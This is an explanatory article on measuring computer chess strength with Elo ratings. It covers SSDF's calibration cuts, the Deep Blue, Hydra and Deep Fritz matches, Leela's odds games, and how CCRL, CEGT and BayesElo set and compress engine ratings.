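# Tracking computer chess progress with Elo ratings, from Deep Blue to Stockfish

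## How Elo ratings work and how the Swedish list tied computers to human players, 1984–2000

An Elo rating measures a chess player's strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, a physics professor in Wisconsin, devised the system for human tournament players. The United States Chess Federation has used it since 1960 and the International Chess Federation (FIDE) since 1970. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) began publishing a rating list for computers in 1984, when the best home machines played like good club players. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Volunteers now run rating lists on which programs play only other programs.

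Ken Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, puts the best programs above 3600 in lecture notes for the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), and counts only 13 people who ever reached 2800 with FIDE. Whether 3600 and 2800 belong on one scale depends on how the computers' ratings were tied to the humans', which SSDF spent sixteen years trying to do.

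### What an engine does

An engine is a program that chooses chess moves. From the current position, it examines the legal moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on, skipping lines that cannot change its choice. It scores the position at the end of each line it examines. A traditional scoring rule adds up the pieces (a pawn counts 1, a knight about 3, a queen about 9) and adjusts the sum for factors such as an exposed king. The engine then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

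Engines give these scores in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A score of +100 centipawns means an advantage of about one pawn. Gunnar Blomstrand, one of SSDF's busiest testers, usually let a game run until one computer evaluated its own position at -10 pawns (-1,000 centipawns), slightly worse than being a queen down.

More time or a faster processor lets an engine search deeper. Its rating therefore applies to a program on a particular machine at a particular time control, the thinking time allowed for a game or a number of moves. International Players Chess News' *A History of Chess Computers* (1986) put the blitz ratings of the newest machines as much as 200 points above their ratings at 40 moves in two hours.

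### From ratings to scores and back

Let D be a player's rating minus the opponent's. The player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400))

With a lead of 100 points, 10^(-0.25) is 0.562, so E is 1/1.562, or 64%. With a lead of 400 points, 10^(-1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or 91%. The 400 in the formula is a choice of unit that makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of ten to one. E is an average score, so it doesn't show how many games are drawn. A player who wins 64 games and loses 36 scores 64%, as does one who wins 28 and draws 72.

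The formula also runs backwards. Someone who scores a fraction p of the points against opponents with an average rating R_avg has a performance rating of roughly

R_p = R_avg + 400 × log10(p / (1 - p))

In 1984 the Novag Super Constellation, a table-top chess computer, took 22 points from 40 games against Americans who averaged 1982. That is 55%, which adds 35 points and gives 2017. The official US rating came out at 2018. (The exact method looks for the rating at which the expected scores against each opponent add up to the actual score. The average is a shortcut, and it works well when the opponents are close in strength.)

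Performance ratings become unreliable when scores are lopsided, and a perfect score gives an infinite rating. The chess statistician Sonas (2003) gives an example in *Computers vs computers and humans*. The program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments at the same venue in Argentina. Its performance rating was about 2740 in the tournament where its opponents averaged 2445, but 2620 in the other, where they averaged 120 points less.

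Adding 500 to every rating on a list leaves every rating difference D, and so every expected score, unchanged. No result between players on the list could show which version was right. Regan calls this "additive invariance" in the University at Buffalo notes. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) contrasted temperature scales, which are set by the freezing and boiling points of water, with chess ratings, which have no such fixed points.

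This causes little trouble among people because FIDE's players form one rating pool, a set of players linked by games against one another. Computers that play only each other form a separate pool. Their games determine the differences between their ratings but not the absolute level, which must be set by an anchor, either a fixed value or a set of reference players. In a computer chess forum exchange that Laight (1999) continued in *Chess Tiger*, the programmer Robert Hyatt said that if monkeys played only monkeys, some could easily have ratings over 2800.

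### How SSDF tested

Göran Grottling, a newspaper journalist, started the list as a hobby project, according to his interview with Mally (1990), *Interview mit dem Interviewer*. The Swedish magazine *PLY* had been printing results between chess computers for years, and in 1984 Grottling spent many evenings turning them into ratings with Elo's conversion table, a pencil and a pocket calculator. A machine called the Prestige ranked first. Thoralf Karlsson, SSDF's chairman, liked the idea, and the list went into the next issue.

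SSDF described its method most fully in a list of questions and answers published in July 1995. Members tested commercial programs and chess computers at home, on their own machines or ones lent by vendors, and SSDF accepted no results from anyone with a commercial interest. Games were played at 40 moves in two hours. In the interview with Mally, Grottling said SSDF used this speed because human Elo ratings came from games at the same speed. A match between two PC programs required two PCs so that each program could think during its opponent's turn. A normal match lasted 20 games, and a computer needed 100 games to get a place on the list. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games.

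SSDF printed a 95% margin beside each rating. Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium was rated 2440, +54/-49, so its true rating probably lay between 2391 and 2494. On a list of 60 computers, about three should fall outside their margins, and nobody can know which. SSDF also warned that two equal computers "may well" split 40 games 28–12 and then 12–28 the next time. This overstates how likely such results are, since a given computer beats an equal opponent by 28–12 or more only about once in a hundred matches, and less often when there are draws. But SSDF's general advice to ignore differences of 10 or 20 points was sound.

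The list recorded progress over time because testers matched new programs against old ones as well as current rivals, and because old games stayed in the calculation after a machine had dropped off the printed list. A 1995 program therefore had a rating relative to a 1985 machine even if the two never met, through a chain of opponents in between. SSDF entered the same program on two processors as two separate computers. Testers included old opponents partly to defend against "killer libraries", stores of prepared opening moves tuned to beat particular competitors. A programmer could prepare for the market leaders but hardly for every old machine the members owned.

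The same links let SSDF estimate how many rating points faster hardware added. In 1990, Grottling found an average gain of 88 points per doubling of speed across nine cases in which one program was tested at two speeds. He thought 70 to 80 was more accurate, and in 1995 the association's figure was about 70. Ratings also rose through software alone. In comments that accompanied ChessBase's *Fritz tops the computer lists again* (2002), Karlsson reported that several programs had gained 50 to 100 points in under three years on unchanged hardware.

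### Moving the level, 1985–1991

All of this concerned the rating gaps between computers. To set the overall level of the list, SSDF entered computers in Swedish tournaments against people and compared the results with the computers' ratings on the list. SSDF then adjusted the level repeatedly, nearly always downwards. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists the reductions, and Karlsson's later account supplies the entry for 1991.

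| Year | Change to every rating on the list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | down 49, then down another 23 |
| 1986 | down 17 to 22 |
| 1987 | down about 3 |
| 1988 | down about 18 |
| 1989 | down about 70 |
| 1991 | level fixed on 337 tournament games against Swedish players, 1987–1991 |
| 2000 | down 100 |

The rating cuts up to 1989 total about 180 points, so the rating of a machine whose strength had not changed since 1984 would have fallen by that much.

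Grottling offered Mally two possible reasons. The list may have started too high, or people may have grown used to playing computers, so that a machine could no longer score against them as it had in 1984. The second reason has some outside support. According to International Players Chess News, someone who regularly played chess computers could expect a new one to seem about 100 points weaker than its real rating, and perhaps another 50 points weaker after many games against that model. These are a magazine's rules of thumb, but they are as large as most of the cuts.

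At that time SSDF adjusted the level every autumn, and in 1990 Grottling expected it to rise for the first time, by about 10 points. From the summer of 1991, the level did not change for nine years. SSDF had based it on the 337 games after discarding older ones because people had since learned to exploit the machines' weaknesses. Mephisto Gideon, a program with 393 games, had a margin of about 36 points either way, so 337 games could fix the level to within about 40 points, which is respectable for the machines that played them.

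Many players did not want computers in their tournaments, and Karlsson later said that SSDF had been unable to play any more games against people "for many years". The programs kept improving, and by December 1999 Chess Tiger was rated 2696 on the Swedish list. Laight pointed out that only 11 people had a higher rating on FIDE's list and asked whether Chess Tiger's could be correct. Chess Tiger's rating was tied to human players only indirectly, through wins over programs that had beaten older programs, and so on back to the machines that had played Swedish club and tournament players around 1990.

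### The cut of August 2000

In August 2000 Karlsson lowered the whole list by 100 points. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) reprinted the announcement and described the evidence behind it. Karlsson had used Chris Carson's compilation of about 100 tournament games played between computers and people with FIDE ratings from 1997 to 2000. The people's average rating was below 2400. Only two events involved really strong opposition, Junior's games at Dortmund and Fritz's at the Dutch championship, both in 2000. Their hardware also differed from SSDF's, so Karlsson had to assume how many points the difference was worth.

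This evidence was thinner than the evidence it replaced. When Mephisto Polgar, a chess computer, first joined the list on 94 games, its rating had a margin of error of 57 points either way. A hundred games against people cannot give a much smaller margin, even before counting any error in the hardware assumptions. The games support the view that the list's ratings had been too high, but they can hardly distinguish a correction of 100 points from one of 60 or 140.

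Karlsson said that SSDF did not know why the list's ratings had run too high. He suggested three possible causes, a combination of them, or "perhaps other factors".

One possible explanation for the cut was a difference between Swedish and international ratings. This would require Swedish players to have higher ratings than equally strong players on FIDE's list. SSDF had only a rough idea of such differences. Its 1995 answers put US ratings about 150 points above Swedish ones, while the version that Laight copied from its website in December 1999 put the difference at 50.

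Another was the "human learning effect", Grottling's old explanation. The third was a "spreading effect" in games between computers, which had already been debated a decade earlier. In the 1990 interview, Grottling discussed a claim by Enrique Irazoqui, a former editor of *Computer Chess Reports*, that such games make the gaps between machines look twice as large as they really are. Grottling saw no sign of that in SSDF's results. Larry Kaufman, the editor at the time, estimated the factor at 1.25, which Grottling thought was probably too high but would not call wrong.

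Three months before the cut, *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* (Tomic, 2000) offered a reason for the stretch. Programs of the time had similar strengths and weaknesses, being good at short tactics and poor at strategy. When one program searches a little deeper than another of the same kind, it wins far more often than it would against a person with different strengths. Suppose the machines that set the 1991 level were rated near 2000 and Chess Tiger was rated 700 points above them. Even by Kaufman's modest factor, those 700 points would be worth only 560 against people, so the top of the list would be 140 points too high.

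These explanations call for different corrections. If people had learned to beat computers in general, or if Swedish ratings ran high, then subtracting 100 points from every rating is about right. If the list was stretched, a flat cut helps at the top but makes the bottom less accurate, because the old machines there already had sensible ratings from their own games against people. Tomic proposed shrinking the gaps instead, by replacing the 400 in the formula with a number between 200 and 300. But with the smaller gaps, the ordinary Elo formula no longer predicts the scores between computers, which the original list did well.

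SSDF changed its account of what its ratings meant when it lowered them. In 1995 it "firmly" believed that a computer playing enough games against Swedish people would end up near its listed rating, and it was reassured by the yearly Aegon tournament in the Netherlands, where people played computers. The same sentences were still on its website in December 1999, less than eight months before the cut. In August 2000 Karlsson wrote that the list gave the relative strength of programs under SSDF's conditions. He added that how well it matched human ratings "will most likely never be established", because the necessary games would never be played.

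In a forum post of December 1999, reposted as *SSDF Ratings are 100% accurate* (Silver, 2004), Albert Silver argued that the list's ratings were not inflated, because they predicted results between the programs on the list and had nothing to do with people. This was nearly right for the list in 1999, though the 337 games had once connected the two pools. But the list's founder, Grottling, told Mally that games between computers were justified only as a substitute for games against people, which were too hard to arrange. Grottling would disown the list if the computer games ever proved irrelevant to play against people.

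SSDF made no further correction in the three years after the cut, and Sonas thought the ratings had kept drifting upwards. The new calibration was also a poor guide to how computers compared with the very best human players, since more than 80% of the people in the calibration games were rated below 2550.

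## Deep Blue and the last games between engines and grandmasters, 1997–2009

Few elite players took part in the games used for SSDF's last calibration, so matches were the only way to tell whether an engine could beat the world champion. There were not many such matches, and the most famous lasted six games.

### Deep Thought and Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of Deep Thought, which students at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s. Deep Thought earned its rating like a human player, by entering tournaments. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* reports that it tied for second place among more than 20 masters in May 1988, then tied for eighteenth at the US Open, where hardware and software bugs hurt its play. Later that year it shared first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles in Los Angeles. The Chess Programming Wiki gives its performance rating there as 2745 and its new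 US rating as 2551. In an online digest (Nagle and Hsu, 1988), Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders, put its performance over 25 consecutive games at about 2660. All three figures are on the American scale, which belongs to a different rating pool from FIDE's.

IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989. Their new machine used hundreds of chips designed only for chess, attached to a 32-processor computer. By 1997 it could evaluate about 200 million positions a second. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that this was twice the speed of the version Kasparov had beaten 4–2 the year before. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had also spent months working full-time on the new machine's chess knowledge.

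Kasparov and Deep Blue played their rematch in New York in May 1997. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists the dates and moves.

| Game | Date | White | Result | Running score (Deep Blue–Kasparov) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | Kasparov | Kasparov won, 45 moves | 0–1 |
| 2 | 4 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won, 45 moves | 1–1 |
| 3 | 6 May | Kasparov | draw, 48 moves | 1.5–1.5 |
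| 4 | 7 May | Deep Blue | draw, 56 moves | 2–2 |
| 5 | 10 May | Kasparov | draw, 49 moves | 2.5–2.5 |
| 6 | 11 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won, 19 moves | 3.5–2.5 |

Both of Deep Blue's wins were odd. Kasparov resigned game 2 in a position he could probably have drawn, as chess players on the internet soon discovered. In game 6 he made a well-known mistake on move seven, which allowed a strong knight sacrifice. Schaeffer and Plaat guessed that he had mixed up the order of two moves. Kasparov later said that he knew about the sacrifice but didn't expect a machine to give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. He concluded that the Deep Blue team had already stored the move in its opening library, in which case the decisive move of the match didn't come from the machine's search of 200 million positions a second.

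### What six games can establish

A score of 3.5 out of 6 is 58.3%. The performance formula turns this into 400 × log10(0.583/0.417), or 58 points above the opponent.

Sources differ on Kasparov's rating. Schaeffer and Plaat give 2820, while *1997 in chess* lists 2795 for January 1997. OlimpBase, an archive of old FIDE lists, has no list between January and July 1997, so 2795 was still his official rating in May. The 2820 figure may include results that FIDE had not yet counted. Based on the official rating, Deep Blue's performance rating was about 2853.

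The uncertainty in Deep Blue's rating is much larger than the 25 points between the two sources. Deep Blue scored 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.14 for the average. A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from 31% to 86%, which corresponds to about 140 rating points below Kasparov to 310 above, or roughly 2655 to 3105. This interval is too narrow because the normal distribution is a poor approximation with six games. Student's t, the usual small-sample correction, widens it to between about 250 points below Kasparov and 660 above.

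A rating difference of zero is well inside both ranges. If Kasparov had played on and drawn game 2, the match would have ended 3–3, and the 58-point difference would have been zero.

More games would have narrowed the interval, but IBM retired the machine. Even with more games, the estimate would still have depended on Kasparov's rating of 2795, which he had earned against people. Against Deep Blue he avoided his usual openings and tried to play slowly, waiting for the machine to make positional mistakes. He wrote afterwards that this worked perfectly in game 1 and never again. Adding 58 to 2795 assumes that he played as well in this unfamiliar style as in his usual one.

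Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances, including at least one missed win in game 4. Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, wrote in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer (2018), *Man Versus Machine*, that he was "absolutely convinced" of the same thing. While preparing for his own match, Kramnik had gone through the 1997 games with the engine Fritz on a laptop. He was shocked to find that Fritz usually chose the same moves as Deep Blue in tactical positions and slightly better ones elsewhere. The match score can't confirm or refute these opinions because they are about the quality of the moves, which Ken Regan later tried to measure.

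### The forecast of 2003

Six years later, it was still unclear whether engines would overtake the best grandmasters. Sonas (2003), in *Man vs Machine*, collected the slower games that engines on the best available hardware had played against people rated 2700 or more, and grouped them by event. The top grandmasters had lost the lead of about 300 points they held a decade earlier, which was enough to win a 100-game match by about 85–15. But neither side had won a match in five years, and the last seven had all been drawn. Sonas concluded that it was not inevitable that computers would surpass the best humans, and that if they did, it might take many years.

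The argument relied on a trend as well as a tie. By Sonas's figures, the top engines' performance rating against people rose from 2444 in 1995–1997 to 2647 in 1998–2000, then by only 62 points, to about 2709, in 2001–2003. All of that last gain came from beating weaker players more heavily. People rated above 2550 were doing as well against engines as they had five years earlier. Coding Horror's *Chess* quotes a related figure from the series, that the top 200 players outside the top 20 were still scoring 35% to 40%.

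People kept up with engines that improved every year partly by learning the engines' weaknesses. Müller and Schaeffer list closed positions, where pawns block the board and plans take many moves, and quiet positions, where a program might damage its own defences instead of waiting. Sonas also found that engines did better as a match went on, though not as a tournament went on. He blamed fatigue and advised grandmasters to play shorter matches. If he was right, the result of a long match depends partly on the human's stamina, since engines don't tire.

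Chrilly Donninger, a statistician and the programmer of the engine Brutus, had already objected to the way Sonas rated engines. In August 2003 Sonas had moved Brutus up to second place among computers after it scored 9 out of 11 at a tournament in Lippstadt, a performance rating of about 2765. In *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?*, Donninger (2003) wrote that an Elo rating is an estimate and means little without a confidence interval. He put the uncertainty at about 10 points either way even after 1,000 games. After 11 games it is well over 100 points, and Donninger expected that proper intervals would show no significant difference between the top programs.

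He also raised the question in his title, because some specialists had shown that they were far stronger against computers than against people. He objected to the Elo model itself too, saying that it underestimates the weaker player's chances when ratings are far apart, because strong players can often hold a draw. An engine's performance rating would then rise with the strength of its opponents even if the engine stayed the same. Shredder's two ratings from Argentina, 120 points apart, could be an example.

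This makes the rise from 2444 to 2647 to 2709 less reliable, because the mix of opponents could have changed between periods. It matters less for the claim about players above 2550, where Sonas compared players of similar strength, but that claim rests on too few games. Seven drawn matches are decent evidence that the two sides were about equal around 2003, but poor evidence about the next five years, because an engine could gain 50 points a year for some time before short matches revealed it.

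Luck also helped the machines or the humans in some of the tied matches. In 2002 Kramnik won two and drew two of his first four games against Deep Fritz, but he blundered a piece in game five and overreached in game six, and the match ended in a tie.

### Adams, Kramnik and a mobile phone

The forecast held for less than two years. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) dated the turn in the engines' favor to October 2004, when engines met grandmasters in Bilbao. In London in June 2005, Hydra, Donninger's special-purpose successor to Brutus, beat Michael Adams, one of the world's ten best players, 5.5–0.5.

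Hydra's match against Adams was as short as Deep Blue's against Kasparov but far more informative. A score of 5.5 out of 6 corresponds to a performance rating 417 points above the opponent's. The method that put Deep Blue's lower limit at 140 points below Kasparov puts Hydra's at about 200 points above Adams. If the two players were equal and a third of their games were drawn, Hydra would score at least 5.5 out of 6 in only about one match in a hundred.

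In late 2006 Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz 4–2, with four draws, and one of his two losses came from overlooking a mate in one. Taken alone, the score puts Deep Fritz's performance 120 points above Kramnik, with an interval from about 15 below to 310 above, which just includes equal strength. But the conditions favoured Kramnik. In the forum discussion *CCRL scaling versus human player*, Picado and Kaufman (2019) disagreed about how much. Larry Kaufman, by then a grandmaster and a developer of the engine Komodo, pointed out that Kramnik could see the engine's opening library during the game and had months to practise against a copy. The organisers also limited the engine's endgame tables, which store perfect play, to positions with five pieces. Jorge Picado replied that this limit was no handicap, because grandmasters blunder in such positions anyway. Kaufman answered that limiting a computer's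 memory is a handicap whatever people can remember, which seems right.

The third result came in Buenos Aires in August 2009, when Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 for a performance rating of 2898. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. The rating is not very reliable, because the opponents averaged a little under 2400 and one more draw in place of a win would have lowered it to about 2770. Still, the phone had dominated a field of masters, and this must have been mostly due to better software.

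Sonas was right about 2003 but wrong about the years that followed. People had found ways to exploit the engines, but they could gain only so much from this, while hardware and software kept improving. Kramnik later wrote that by around 2010 "there was no chance anymore for the human side".

### Why gaps between engines shrink against people

Sonas's comparison of engines' gains against each other and against people has held up. Top engines gained about 200 points on SSDF's list in the three years after it cut its ratings in 2000, but their performance against people rose by only 62. Human learning could explain some of the difference. The rest may come from the spreading effect, in which games between engines stretch rating gaps.

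Sonas argued that searching 17 moves deep instead of 15 is a big advantage against another engine but matters less against a person, who looks nowhere near that far ahead. He added that programmers could play thousands of games against old engines and find holes in their opening libraries, which raises a new engine's rating on the list but helps much less against a grandmaster.

Tomic, who had blamed the engines' similar styles, also offered a geometric analogy in which each improvement is a step of length one. If engines can improve in only one respect, two steps always take an engine two units away from its rival. If they can improve in two respects, the steps may point in different directions, which reduces the distance to √2, or 1.41. Tomic averaged the possible cases and got 1.80 units for two respects and 1.71 for three. (If each step is equally likely to go in any of the directions,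 the averages fall to 1.71 and 1.61.) People differ in more respects than engines, so the same number of improvements should separate them less. The analogy doesn't show that chess strength behaves like distance, and it can't supply the size of the correction.

A rule of thumb for the size appeared in the 2019 forum thread, which xr_a_y, the author of an engine, had started by asking how to convert engine ratings to human ones. The engine ratings came from CCRL, a volunteer group that rates engines against each other. Kai Laskos suggested treating 2800 as equal on both scales and shrinking every gap from there by a factor of 0.7:

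FIDE rating ≈ 2800 - 0.7 × (2800 - CCRL rating)

An engine rated 2300 by CCRL would then play like a person rated 2450. Applying the factor is the same as replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with 280, which is within Tomic's range of 200 to 300.

Laskos gave no games to support his formula. Kaufman accepted a factor of 0.7 for another engine list but preferred about 0.85 for CCRL's slower games, because CCRL's rating software already compresses the gaps between ratings. He also thought 2800 was the wrong meeting point, since even an engine rated 2700 by CCRL should reach more than 2800 against people. His evidence included nine games by the engine Junior in 1998 and the matches of 2003 and 2006. Another participant mentioned an old chess computer, the Mephisto Roma, rated 2075 on a list thought to be close to FIDE's and about 1575 on CCRL's. Laskos's formula would convert the CCRL rating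 to 1943, and reaching 2075 would require a factor of about 0.59. The suggested values therefore run from about 0.59 to 0.85, and the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

### Giving up a knight

By the 2010s equal matches had little point, but engines and grandmasters still play when the engine starts with fewer pieces. The best record of these games comes from Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that evaluates positions with a neural network. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two matches from 2024 in which Leela played without a knight. David Navara won the first 7–3. Nine months later Leela, using a network trained for such games, won 9.5–4.5 against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's.

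Those games were fast. The first knight-odds match at a slow speed followed in January 2025, against Joel Benjamin, who had helped prepare Deep Blue. He was now rated 2473 and had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost instantly. Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five, according to Kaufman, who helps run the project, in the thread containing Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The next day Kaufman reported that Fabiano Caruana, second on FIDE's list, had lost 8.5–0.5 at the same odds with three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and then 9.5–4.5 when Leela gave up a rook instead.

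Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers a larger slow event, with prize money and precautions against cheating. Leela played 31 games without a rook against people who averaged 2166, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5, for a performance rating of 2321. In blitz games at the same odds against the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in the slow games. Leela's rating on equal terms therefore can't be calculated by adjusting for the rook with a fixed number of points.

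Kaufman estimates from such games that, at slow speeds, Leela without a rook is an even match for a player rated about 2400, and without a knight for one rated about 2600. The rook estimate has some support, but the knight estimate is less certain. Leela's performance against Benjamin was only about 2430, and although its search was later strengthened, the Jerusalem event added just two knight-odds games. Leela won both, one of them against a 2463-rated master. Kaufman took this as confirmation, but two games are weak evidence.

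Even larger handicaps are possible in blitz. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score above 50% over 30 games against Leela, with Leela starting without its queen and the player without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes several days of failed attempts by grandmasters and international masters before Jeffery Xiong won the prize, scoring 20–14 at three minutes a game plus one second a move.

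Leela's odds networks are trained to set problems for an opponent who is ahead, so these results don't describe an ordinary engine. But engines now beat elite grandmasters at blitz from positions that would normally be lost, and the margin is too large to be explained by how engine ratings are anchored to human ones. This rules out the sceptical view that engines only look superhuman because they are rated against each other.

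### When did engines pass people?

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman computer chess to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on SSDF's list, above Kasparov's highest FIDE rating of 2851. AI Impacts puts the first complete chess program, written in 1957, at about 800, the level of a human beginner, so progress from beginner to superhuman took 49 years. AI Impacts admits that the starting point is uncertain, because the 800 comes from a graph without a source and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 around 1950.

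The end point depends on SSDF's anchor. Without the 100-point cut of August 2000, every later rating would be 100 points higher, and an engine would have passed 2851 when the published list reached about 2751. According to Sonas, the top engine passed 2750 in about 2002. The crossing would therefore come four years earlier, reducing the 49 years to 45.

If SSDF had cut the list by 200 points instead, Rybka's 2902 would have been 2802. The leader had gained about 100 points between July 2003 and 2006, and at that rate, gaining the remaining 49 points would have delayed the crossing by another year and a half. Shifting the list by 100 points either way therefore moves the date from 2006 to about 2002 or to 2007–2008, even with the same game results.

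If the SSDF list exaggerates the rating gaps between engines, then engines also overtook the best human players later than the list suggests. The people in SSDF's calibration games had an average rating of a little under 2400. If gaps above 2400 are multiplied by Laskos's factor of 0.7, Rybka's 2902 is equivalent to only about 2750 against people.

The matches show, independently of the ratings, when engines overtook the best players. The two were level in 2003, Hydra beat Adams easily in 2005, and Kramnik lost to an engine in 2006 under conditions that favoured him. AI Impacts' date is therefore about right, although the comparison of 2902 with 2851 is weak evidence for it.

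## Stockfish, Leela and lists with no human players, 2005–2026

While engines were overtaking grandmasters, volunteers set up new rating lists with no human players. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* dates CCRL and a similar group, Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), to 2005. CCRL's May 2026 blitz list is based on 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs (CCRL, 2026). With so many games, the margin of error for a leading engine is only about ten points, but the overall level of the ratings still has to come from an anchor.

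### CCRL's anchor

CCRL set the level of its ratings to match SSDF's. Adam Hair, a CCRL tester, described the method in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*. The group took 14 engines that were on both lists on 24 November 2006 and set their average CCRL rating equal to their average SSDF rating. CCRL ratings are therefore connected to human players only through SSDF, which had based its own level on about a hundred tournament games when it lowered its ratings in August 2000.

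CCRL lowered its ratings by 100 points in 2012, probably in May or soon after. Graham Banks, who announced the change, said CCRL's ratings had been well above those on other lists. Hair added that a majority of members had agreed and that statistical accuracy had nothing to do with it. Neither mentioned new games against people. Piotr Cichy, a forum member, pointed out that CEGT's ratings used to be about 50 points below CCRL's. CEGT had just cut its own by 200, so the gap grew to 150 despite CCRL's change.

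Hair then asked whether CCRL should drop the comparison with people and set the top engine to zero, so that every other rating would show how far that engine was behind. "Yuck would be my reaction," Dan Honeycutt replied, because anyone who plays chess has a feel for what 2000 or 3000 means. Michiguel objected that the top engine keeps changing, which makes it a poor fixed point, and said the average of about 16 engines with many games would be far more stable. CRoberson wanted to publish only the ranking. Hair answered that this would hide gaps such as the one between Rybka 4.1 and Fritz 13, which were sixth and seventh on one list even though Fritz was nowhere near as strong. In the end Hair thought that too many readers would object to losing numbers that look like human ratings.

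The German tester Stefan Pohl has given up on comparing engine ratings with human ones. His *VLTC Stockfish testing* (Pohl, 2026) calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, and fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905. Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates engines in automated matches, has tried to link engine ratings to human ones again by running some of its engines on the chess site Lichess, but cautions that the two scales aren't directly comparable.

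### Rating every game at once

FIDE updates a player's rating as results come in:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score - expected score)

K is 10 for players who have reached 2400, so such a player gains 5 points for beating an equal opponent. FIDE doesn't recalculate old games. If newcomers start with ratings that are too high, they pass the extra points to players who beat them, and ratings across the whole pool can drift.

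Engine lists instead use a program to find the ratings that make the full record of results, old and new, most probable. An engine's rating can change years after its last game because its former opponents have played new ones.

De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, asked whether CCRL's blitz ratings were inflated, since Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3600 in slower games but almost 3800 in blitz. John Kominek, who tests engines as a hobby, replied that the two lists were unconnected pools and that inflation "does not apply" to ratings computed all at once. Pohl disagreed, saying that computer ratings always inflate and that SSDF had needed to cut its own. Kominek is right that points do not accumulate in such a list over time, but SSDF cut its ratings to bring them back into line with human ratings.

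### How much a draw counts

CCRL and CEGT also use different software. CEGT's program, Ordo, essentially applies the ordinary Elo formula, in which a draw is half a point. CCRL's program, BayesElo, estimates wins, losses and draws separately. Ignoring the advantage of playing White, its formulas for a player with a lead of D points are

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ - D)/400))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ + D)/400))

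and the rest of the games are draws. The setting δ determines how often equal players draw. With δ at 192, each wins a quarter of the games and half are draws.

In BayesElo's model, the probability of a draw is proportional to P(win) × P(loss), so a draw pulls two ratings together as strongly as a win and a loss combined. An engine that draws 10 games and loses 10 scores 25%, which puts it 191 points behind its opponent on the ordinary Elo formula. After its usual rescaling, BayesElo gives a gap of about 150 points if the draw parameter δ is set so that equal players draw a quarter of their games, and about 165 if it is set so that they draw half.

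The effect is large over a whole list. In July 2020, Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, noted that the two lists agreed near 3500, but CCRL's ratings were 200 to 250 points higher for engines as strong as good amateurs. He attributed the difference to the software. An engine rated 2300 by CCRL would then be 1,200 points below a 3500-rated engine on CCRL's list and about 1,425 points below it on CEGT's.

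The replies to Kaufman included games that suggest CCRL and CEGT both underrate older engines. Rebel Century drew a four-game match in 2001 with Loek van Wely, then rated 2714, but CCRL rated the engine 2543 and CEGT rated it 2379. Deep Fritz 10 was rated 2830 by CCRL and 2659 by CEGT. The CEGT rating would have made it an underdog against Kramnik, whom Deep Fritz beat 4–2. These are few games, but they suggest that engine ratings should be higher, whereas SSDF lowered its ratings in 2000.

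By July 2012 CCRL had recalculated its main lists with new BayesElo settings, according to *CCRL 40/4 lists updated (28th July 2012)* (2012). The testers discussed the subject again in *CCRL question re bayeselo*, a thread that included Modern Times (2024). When they let BayesElo estimate δ from all the games at 40 moves in 15 minutes, the estimate was 194, and the ratings spread out about as far as Ordo's. But no single δ fits the whole list. On CCRL's blitz list, engines rated near 2500 draw about a quarter of their games against similar opponents, while those near 3750 draw more than 80%. Kaufman concluded that a constant δ compresses the ratings at the top of the list and stretches them at the bottom.

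### Fishtest, AlphaZero and NNUE

Stockfish, which has led most of these lists in recent years, is a free program that Tord Romstad, Marco Costalba and Joona Kiiski released in 2008. Since 2013 its developers have tested nearly every change on Fishtest, a network of computers lent by volunteers. Fishtest plays the changed version against the current one and, as results come in, compares two hypotheses, for example that the change adds nothing to the program's rating and that it adds 2 points. The test stops when the results favour one hypothesis strongly enough, typically by about 19 to 1.

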